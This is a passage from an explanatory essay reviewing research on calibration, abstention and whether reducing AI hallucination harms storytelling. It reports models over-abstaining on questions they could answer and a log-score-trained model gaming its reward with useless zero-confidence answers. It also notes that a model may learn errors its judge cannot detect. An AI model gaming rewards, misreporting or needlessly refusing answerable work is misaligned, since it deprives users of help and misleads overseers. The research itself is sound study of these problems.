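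A model that has a 30% chance of being right, and says so, scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it is right and −0.3² = −0.09 if it is wrong. Its average score is 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. It could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately useless answer with zero confidence, but it would then score 0, slightly less than the average for an honest guess.

With a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score, the same honest guess averages about −0.31, and the useless answer scores higher. The researchers tried both scores in a toy task where a model had to predict the next of several options. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time, and its confidence was accurate. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its calibration was almost perfect but its accuracy was 0.

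A model can be trained to report its confidence honestly and still do its task. A defender of premise 4 could cite the logarithmic model, which lost its ability to do the task under such training. But that loss came from a badly chosen rule, and the researchers avoided it by changing one term in the reward.

### Whether the user wants a story

A model that has learned to abstain would be tiresome if it refused to make up a ghost story, so it needs to recognize when invention is welcome. Context can make this sort of difference. In the Michael Batkin example, the same model guessed pickleball when continuing a text and declined to answer when acting as an assistant. But users ask assistants for both facts and stories, so an assistant also has to tell which one a request calls for.

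Some evidence suggests that language models represent truth internally. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that, in sufficiently large models, the internal activity for simple true statements, such as which country a city is in, differs consistently from the activity for false ones. But this difference does not distinguish errors from fiction, since a sentence about Sherlock Holmes's flat is untrue without being an error.

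In 2025 Samantha Dies and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from others using the internal activity of 16 open models. They then changed how the classifiers had to label two kinds of sentence that are neither true nor false in the ordinary way: claims from well-known fiction, and factual-sounding claims about things that do not exist. Relabelling the claims about non-existent things changed the classifiers' other outputs much more than relabelling the fictional claims did. Models therefore seem to represent familiar fiction fairly separately from fact, but claims about unfamiliar things less distinctly.

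This is of limited help to a storyteller. A model may have learned that Holmes is fictional from thousands of pages about him, but the heroine of a new story is as unfamiliar to it as Wilson Brown. The finding does not show that a model keeps track of which details it has just made up. A model could invent a village for a story and, twenty messages later, recommend it as a real place to visit. People who had to invent events for Chrobak and Zaragoza made the same kind of mistake after eight weeks, although a model can still read the earlier request as long as it remains in the conversation.

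Many requests also mix fact and fiction. Someone who asks for a speech in which Jean de Coras explains his doubts about the Martin Guerre case wants the model to invent the words, but probably not to change where the trial took place. The supermarket customers who asked for an original drink wanted a new recipe that was also safe. A model that treated every request as either all fact or all fiction would get both partly wrong, so it has to decide claim by claim. Users can help by saying what the model may invent, much as OpenAI wants question writers to state how confident an answer should be.

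There is less evidence for this kind of recognition than for signals and rewards. But recognition matters most for premise 4, because a model that cannot tell the two kinds of request apart may become cautious in its fiction too.

### What declining costs

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but does not penalise declining to answer, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the model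 scored 54 on a revised version of the test.

Models can raise this score by knowing more or by guessing less. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers (68%) but ranked behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 on the main score.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including those where the model declined to answer. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one, not how often it is wrong overall, so a model that declined every question would score zero. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI had pointed out that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori,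 while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

Two leading models from autumn 2026 show that a more cautious model can answer fewer questions correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Argon answered 51% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%. (Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* puts Astra's hallucination rate at 54%, which makes little difference here.) We can use these figures to calculate how often each model was wrong and how it would have scored under the penalties that OpenAI's researchers propose.

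| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 51 | 63 |
| Wrong | 7 | 19 |
| Declined or only partly right | 42 | 18 |
| Score with no penalty | 51 | 63 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 44 | 44 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 29 | 6 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −15 | −107 |

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Astra and Argon tie, because Astra gave 12 more right answers and about 12 more wrong ones. Argon's caution is therefore an advantage only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which is likely for questions about drug doses but unlikely for a pub quiz. With a penalty of 9, declining every question would score better than either model did, though a model that knew the penalty could have answered less often.

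For OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA, caution seemed to sacrifice very few correct answers, because o4-mini's extra answers were nearly all wrong. Between Argon and Astra, about half of the extra answers were right. The tests and models are different, so this doesn't prove a trend. But it makes sense that when a model knows more, more of the answers it withholds out of caution would have been right.

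The better a model can tell which of its answers are wrong, the fewer right answers it has to lose by declining to answer. If it could tell perfectly, it could withhold only the wrong ones. In 2024 Qinyuan Cheng and colleagues trained models on examples of saying "I don't know" and found that the models could become too cautious, declining questions they were able to answer. Further training on which of two responses was better reduced the problem. So part of the loss comes from crude training, and a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones should reduce the rest.

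Users may also dislike a cautious model. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When its replies included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often. They also got more of the questions right, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers. The same year, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that the human ratings developers use in post-training were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty. Training on such ratings may teach a model to sound sure, even while another part of its training rewards it for admitting doubt.

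This is a commercial reason to keep models confident, and it helps explain the "magic" that Altman said people like. But Kim's participants were better off with the replies they trusted less, so users' preferences don't show what a model needs to answer well.

### Leaving out a claim instead of an answer

A choice between answering and declining suits a question about a birthday, but not a request for someone's life story. A life story contains many claims, some of which the model may get right more reliably than others. OpenAI mentions hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. It also warns that exact probabilities can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

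Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to leave out the claims it was least sure of. They made their training examples in five steps:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote a biography.
2. GPT-4 split the biography into separate facts.
3. Mistral judged whether each fact was true or false, and the probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence.
4. The researchers removed the least confident facts, one at a time, until a chosen share of the remaining facts agreed with Wikipedia.
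5. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a coherent paragraph, keeping the original wording where it could.

They then trained Mistral on these shortened biographies so it could write them in a single pass at whatever accuracy a user asked for.

They tested it on 183 people who were not in the training data. When users asked for complete accuracy, 23.6% of the biographies contained only facts that Wikipedia supported, up from 0% without the training. Instructing the untrained model to include only what it was confident of did not help. At the 90% level, 3.8% of its biographies met the target with that instruction and 5.5% met it without, compared with 12.6% for the trained model.

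The trained model still failed most of the time. Some of those failures may have been scored unfairly, because a true fact missing from Wikipedia counts as an error, and Wikipedia often says little about obscure people. Gong and colleagues also report that training made the biographies slightly more informative at the same level of accuracy, but they define informativeness inconsistently, once as the number of supported facts relative to length and once as the total number of facts, right or wrong. They tested only one small model, on English biographies.

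Leaving out claims can still produce a readable story. Suppose someone asks about Ada Penhallow, an imaginary Victorian engraver, and a model drafts this:

"Ada Penhallow was born in Falmouth in 1861. She learned engraving from her uncle, and in London she won a competition, which persuaded the Admiralty to let her engrave its sea charts. In 1890 she married a naval officer. After losing her sight she went home to Falmouth, where she taught children to draw the harbour."

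| Claim | Model's confidence |
|---|---|
| She was born in Falmouth | 97% |
| The year was 1861 | 55% |
| Her uncle taught her engraving | 60% |
| She engraved charts for the Admiralty in London | 96% |
| She won a competition that got her the work | 15% |
| She married a naval officer in 1890 | 20% |
| She lost her sight | 93% |
| She went home and taught children to draw | 92% |

If the model leaves out everything below 90%, it gets this:

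"Ada Penhallow was born in Falmouth. She engraved sea charts for the Admiralty in London. After losing her sight, she returned to Falmouth and taught children to draw the harbour."

It could also keep the two middling claims by making one less precise and hedging the other, and admit the gap that the competition had filled:

"Ada Penhallow was born in Falmouth around 1860, and may have learned engraving from her uncle. In London she engraved sea charts for the Admiralty, though I don't know how she got the work. After losing her sight she went home to Falmouth, where she taught children to draw the harbour."

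Both versions are still narratives, with events in order and a turn when she loses her sight. The competition was good plot and explained something, which is probably why the model produced it. The hedged version drops the competition but makes clear that there is something to explain, which the shorter version leaves out with no sign of the omission.

If the model had to accept or decline the request as a whole, it would say nothing about her. If its confidence is accurate and the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are right is less than 1%. Even the four claims in the shorter version have only an 80% chance of all being right (0.97 × 0.96 × 0.93 × 0.92). A model that answered only when it was 90% sure of having made no mistake would therefore decline to give even the shorter version, although it is more than 90% sure of each claim. If the threshold applies to each claim instead,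 the model can include what it says about the charts and leave out the competition.

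## What happens to storytelling when fabrication is reduced

Ada Penhallow's biography was still a story without its doubtful claims because the model could leave them out one at a time. Developers often have to use less precise methods. They change how a model picks its words or retrain it, and either can affect everything it writes. If Premise 4 is true, a model will tell stories less well once it makes less up.

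To test how reducing fabrication affects storytelling, researchers have to change a model and then measure its writing. But the first numbers on the question came from comparing existing texts.

### Whether made-up replies read more like stories

Sui and colleagues, who defended confabulation as a narrative impulse, measured how story-like the replies were in three dialogue collections. They trained a small language model on Reddit posts to recognise stories, then scored each reply by the model's estimated probability that it was a story.

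| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Average score, hallucinated | Average score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies have the higher average in every row, but scores vary a lot within each group. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random hallucinated reply would score higher than a random truthful one about 65% of the time in FaithDial but only 53% of the time in HaluEval, which is close to chance. In HaluEval, the cutoff for the most story-like quarter of replies is slightly higher for truthful replies (0.768) than for hallucinated ones (0.759).

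The difference is therefore smallest in HaluEval, the collection in which a modern chatbot, ChatGPT, wrote the hallucinations. But ChatGPT had been told to write plausible false replies, so it was fabricating on request rather than confabulating.

FaithDial's original replies came from people discussing a topic with a Wikipedia passage to draw on. Annotators labelled a reply as hallucinated if the passage did not support it. Suppose the passage is about beekeeping and someone replies, "My grandfather kept bees, and they stung him every summer." This reply is a hallucination by that definition even if it is true, and it is also a very short story. The truthful group includes replies that annotators classed as generic or uncooperative, which are unlikely to tell a story. FaithDial may show only that people's replies are more story-like when they go beyond the passage, which people can do without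 making anything up.

Annotators also rewrote FaithDial's hallucinated replies to fit the passage, and the new versions were generally less story-like. This is closer to an experiment because it compares two versions of the same reply. But the annotators had to stay within the passage, so they would have cut the claim that the grandfather kept bees even if it were true.

Sui and colleagues then tested whether story-like replies are also more coherent, using another model trained to spot deliberately damaged dialogues. Because they had 65,287 replies, the link they found is very unlikely to be chance, but it is extremely weak. Its pseudo R-squared, a measure of how well one score predicts the other, is 0.004, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Even if telling stories did make replies more coherent, which the researchers do not claim, a speaker could get the same benefit from a true story.

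### Variety and errors in quiz answers

In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) looked for a trade-off between hallucination and creativity inside language models. A model processes text through a series of layers and normally picks each word from the output of the last one. The researchers had four Llama models, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answer from earlier layers as well. They asked each quiz question 50 times, and every question had at least three accepted answers. They measured hallucination as the share of wrong answers, and creativity as the number of right answers that differed in meaning.

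One question is what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. "Nothing happens" and "They go through your system" count as two creative answers. The most imaginative reply, "You will grow a watermelon in your stomach", counts only as a hallucination.

Both measures rose when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less likely words more often. Suppose that at a low temperature a model answers "Nothing happens" 50 times, giving one kind of right answer and no errors. At a higher temperature it might give 40 right answers of four kinds and ten wrong ones. The new kinds of right answer and the errors both come from picking words more randomly. But someone who wanted four different right answers could ask for a list and check it, instead of asking 50 times and accepting every answer.

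The larger models also tended to score higher on both measures. When He and colleagues combined creativity and accuracy into one score, an earlier layer often scored higher than the last one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the eighth of 32 layers scored highest. So even by these measures, the amount of accuracy lost for a given amount of variety is not fixed.

The researchers call their definition of creativity narrow, and they tested no stories. In a story, the watermelon in the stomach could be an excellent answer. Because the study is about variety among true statements, it resembles the mathematical results on validity and breadth, in which a cautious system loses some true statements but no fiction.

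### Three methods for reducing errors

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether three existing methods for reducing hallucination made models less creative. They had expected all three to do so.

In the first method, Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers those questions and revises the draft. For Penhallow's biography, one question might be whether the Admiralty ever held a competition for engravers.

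The second, Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa), compares the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer each time the model picks a word, and favours words that have become more likely in between. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Washington State. An early layer may give a high score to Seattle, the state's best-known city, while later layers shift towards Olympia, the right answer. Subtracting the early layer's scores widens Olympia's lead over Seattle.

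The third, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training.

The researchers measured creativity with two tests. In the first, models solved programming problems under rules that banned more and more techniques. A model scored well on divergent creativity if it used techniques that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. In the second, models revised a story by GPT-4 to meet between 7 and 39 requirements. A story scored higher on divergent creativity the less often it repeated the same sequence of two, three or four words.

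| Method | Change in programming score | Change in story score |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| Contrasting layers | mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Chain of Verification helps because questioning a draft makes a model consider other ideas, though they did not test this explanation. They did investigate why contrasting layers reduced variety, by trying to predict from a model's internal activity, as it worked on a programming problem, whether its solution would be novel. The early layers, which this method subtracts, gave better predictions than the later ones. When the researchers strengthened the layers most closely tied to creativity and weakened those least closely tied to it, some models produced more varied output without solving fewer problems.

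Retrieval probably did little for the programming problems because the documents were unsuitable. The problems are set in short narratives, while the collection held tutorials and technical documentation. The researchers did not use retrieval on the stories because it was unclear what a model should look up for a story.

The first two methods roughly match different meanings of suppressing confabulation. Contrasting layers changes how a model produces every word, in stories as well as factual answers, and it made the text less varied. Chain of Verification lets a model draft freely and then judges the draft, which is how Bown described human creative work, and it made the text more varied. If checking and inventing were opposed, as premise 4 implies, adding a check should have reduced variety.

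However, the researchers did not measure hallucination in these tests. Earlier work found that the methods reduce errors on factual questions, but nobody knows whether they did so here. It is also unclear what would count as an error in a story whose events are all invented.

The measure of variety in stories is also very crude. In the text "He opened the door. He opened the letter.", five of the seven two-word sequences are distinct, as are five of the six three-word sequences and all five four-word sequences. Multiplying these shares gives 0.60. A shuffled list of eight different words would score a perfect 1, and a ballad with a good refrain would score low. The score also tends to fall as a text gets longer, so a method could raise it just by making stories shorter.

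A second story score is more relevant to premise 4. It multiplies an AI judge's rating of coherence by the share of requirements the story met. Neither Chain of Verification nor contrasting layers changed this score much, so the method that made the wording more repetitive did little harm to the story as a whole.

### Training a model for faithfulness and writing

Retraining is a better test than any of these methods because researchers can train copies of one model for different goals and measure both hallucination and writing. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HARPO* at the technology company Huawei, mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

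The model was trained on summarising, answering questions about a given text and creative writing. In the first two tasks, hallucination meant content that the source text did not support. A second model, trained on examples in which people had marked the unsupported passages, acted as judge. In a separate test, the judge caught about 72% of the replies that people had marked, and about 86% of its flags were correct.

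The researchers tested creative writing and general ability with a standard set of prompts, on which an AI judge compares a model's replies with a reference model's. Higher scores are better in the last two columns below.

| Training given to Qwen3-4B | Summaries with unsupported content | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 7.34% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
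| Only against hallucination | 0.72% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Only for writing | 24.31% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Both, with the two rewards averaged | 3.73% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| Both, with a gated reward | 1.08% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

The last row shows that fewer unsupported statements don't have to mean worse writing. Compared with the original, that model produced 85% fewer summaries with unsupported content and scored 62% higher on creative writing. Taken alone, the second and third rows would look like strong support for premise 4, because training only against hallucination cut the creative writing score by 43%, and training only for writing more than tripled the share of summaries with unsupported content.

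The second row is also weaker evidence than it looks for Premise 4, the claim that narration in particular depends on confabulation. Training only against hallucination reduced the model's general ability even more, by 53%, so it seems to have harmed whatever the model was not practising. It also shortened the model's summaries, and if other replies shrank too, that could lower the model's score on many kinds of task.

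Training only for writing increased hallucination in summaries, but not on every task. On questions that required combining several documents, the rate fell slightly, from 3.29% to 2.66%.

Under the gated reward, a reply with no unsupported content earns 1 point plus a reward for the quality of its writing. Any other reply loses points in proportion to how much of it is unsupported, and earns nothing for its writing. Here is how four summaries would score if the writing reward ran from 0 to 1.

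| Summary | Writing reward | Averaged reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull, fully supported | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Lively, fully supported | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Dull, one tenth unsupported | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.1 |
| Lively, one tenth unsupported | 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.1 |

With averaging, a model can score higher by making an unsupported summary livelier. The gate prevents this gain until the model removes the unsupported part, after which it has as much reason as before to write well.

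The formula makes no exception for fiction. A request for a ghost story comes with no source text, so a very literal judge would mark the ghost as unsupported and cancel the reward for writing. The creative scores rose, which suggests that the judge rarely did this. A reward designed for both tasks would be safer if it took the user's request into account.

A defender of premise 4 can still point out that the model trained only for writing scored 43.35%, far above the 27.54% of the model trained for both. The writing-only model had the highest writing score in the table and was also the least faithful. Part of the gap in writing scores may come from dividing the training between two goals, as it would with any two different skills. The order of training also mattered a great deal. Yu and colleagues started with 95% creative tasks and reduced them to 5% by the end. When they reversed the order,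 the model scored 34.30% on creative writing, but 9.64% of its summaries had unsupported content. A fixed mix of tasks did worse than the original order on both measures. The model seems to have been best at what it had practised last, as if later training had partly overwritten earlier training.

Before any of this training, the three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored 7.04%, 16.95% and 33.76% on creative writing, and 11.07%, 7.34% and 4.93% of their summaries were unsupported. So the better writers hallucinated less, whereas hallucination would increase with storytelling skill if the argument were right. Larger models are usually better at most things, so this does not show that good writing prevents hallucination. The pattern also conflicts with the quiz results, in which larger models tended to be both more creative and more often wrong. But those results depended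 on picking answers at random from every layer of a model, whereas these came from models working normally.

Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences, such as the one between 28.83% and 27.54%, may be due to chance. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The judge that rewarded the model in training also measured its hallucinations afterwards, so the model may partly have learned to produce errors that this judge misses. That problem doesn't affect the creative writing scores, which came from a different judge.

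A larger limit is that the study's definition of hallucination includes any unsupported content, even a true fact that the model adds to a summary. The study also did not test whether the model made up facts when answering from memory. To learn how reducing that kind of fabrication affects storytelling, researchers would have to compare a model's stories from before and after it learned to say "I don't know" when asked for Kalai's birthday.

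### Why AI fiction is often flat

Many readers find AI stories predictable and full of clichés. If training against false statements caused this, premise 4 would have some support from everyday experience. Peiqi Sui, the first author of the 2024 defence of confabulation, makes a case of this kind in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), arguing that fiction needs uncertainty and that developers train models to avoid it partly to reduce hallucination.

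Sui gave 28 models the openings of published stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers, and had each model write a next sentence as long as the author's. Each model then scored both sentences for surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns the words a lower probability. The authors' sentences had two to four times the surprisal of the models' own.

Much of this difference came from having a model score its own sentences. A model picks words to which it assigns high probability, so its sentences are bound to get low surprisal scores. When a separate model scored sentences from four other models, the surprisal of human sentences was only 1.02 to 1.16 times as high as that of the models' sentences.

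Another measure held up better. It compares how likely a sentence is after the story so far with how likely it is on its own, which shows how much the sentence depends on the preceding text. Even with a separate scorer, the models' sentences depended more on that text than the authors' did. The gap appeared in creative writing, essays and news, and was widest in creative writing.

Sui found that base models already show the gap, and that it mostly widens after post-training. The evidence for widening is strongest for surprisal, where each model scored itself. On the more reliable measure, for the *New Yorker* stories, the gap widened in seven of 11 pairs of base and instruction-trained models, stayed the same in one and narrowed in three. Post-training teaches models many things at once, and the comparison cannot show which of them made the stories more predictable. Sui also suggests other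 causes, such as raters who prefer familiar text and a training penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself.

Predictable fiction is just as made up as surprising fiction, and this matters more for premise 4. Suppose a model continues the story about the woman on the platform, just after the man has asked her to hold his dog. It could write "She smiled and took the lead" or "The dog seemed to know her name." The second sentence is more surprising, but nobody has evidence for either. A model that always chose the more predictable sentence would write dull stories and still fabricate just as much.

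It is also unclear how much surprise improves a story. Sui compared surprisal with writing-quality scores from an automatic judge trained on experts' preferences, and used no human judges. The average correlations were only about 0.07 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match, although they were mostly in the same direction across models. In about a third of the cases, quality scores were highest when surprisal was well above average but not extreme.

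Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that builds models for writing fiction, acted on a similar diagnosis in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. They started from a base model with 14 billion parameters instead of an assistant because developers train assistants to be truthful and direct, while novels contain liars, unreliable narrators and secrets. They trained the base model on about 6,000 out-of-copyright books, each with a detailed plan that another model had worked out from the text. The model learned to write a plan first and then the book.

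They tested first chapters against seven standards from narrative theory, such as whether characters respond when their goals are blocked. Other language models extracted the relevant facts from each chapter, and fixed rules decided whether it passed. The new model did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all seven standards and better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on four. One of the largest differences was in whether important questions stayed open at the end of the chapter. The new model passed this test 32.2% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each passed less than 8% of the time.

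This result does not fit premise 4 well. A chapter that solves its own mystery usually contains more invention than one that leaves it unsolved. The assistants failed because they filled gaps too soon, yet filling gaps is what storytellers have to do according to the argument. Iser, who thought gaps draw readers into a story, would have expected this failure. Sui also warns that fiction suffers when models remove the gaps, although the 2024 paper had defended the impulse to fill them.

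A model doesn't have to make false assertions to write liars and unreliable narrators, either. A novelist who writes a liar's speech is not lying, and an honest model could write one too. Zierstek and colleagues may be right that current training blurs this distinction, but their experiment can't show it. They compared their model with assistants that differed from it in size, training data and purpose. None of those assistants was trained on the same books, so the books alone may explain the improvement.

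The new model was also bad at keeping to its own plans. For original fiction, a short preview of the book scored 93.7% for following the user's request, but the full plan scored 54.2% for following the preview, and the first chapter scored 39.2% for following the plan. Claude Opus 4.8, an assistant trained to be truthful, remained better at keeping a character's goal active and making the opening situation clear, abilities that matter to a coherent narrative as much as mystery does.

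### What readers prefer

All these experiments used programs to measure the writing. Researchers have also collected human judgements of AI fiction, but mostly for other purposes. In a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, creative writing experts applied 14 tests of creativity to stories from *The New Yorker* and from the leading chatbots of 2023. The chatbots' stories passed only a tenth to a third as many tests as the magazine's.

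The same year, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some people use story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with this help to be more creative on average, but the stories were also more alike. So a measure of variety across stories might show a loss here, and it can miss the improvement readers notice in individual stories.

A later study by Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) is more useful for explaining flat fiction. The researchers asked trained writers and several AI models to write short passages in the style of well-known authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers retrained a ChatGPT model on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the model's passages. Further analysis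 suggested that clichés and similar habits had put readers off, and that the retraining had removed most of those habits.

The retrained model started as an assistant, so a model does not need to start as a base model to write fiction that experts like. The study did not check whether retraining also led the model to make more false statements when asked for facts, and a defender of premise 4 could suspect that it did. But the model made up its passages both before and after retraining, so a new tendency to fabricate does not explain why readers changed their minds.
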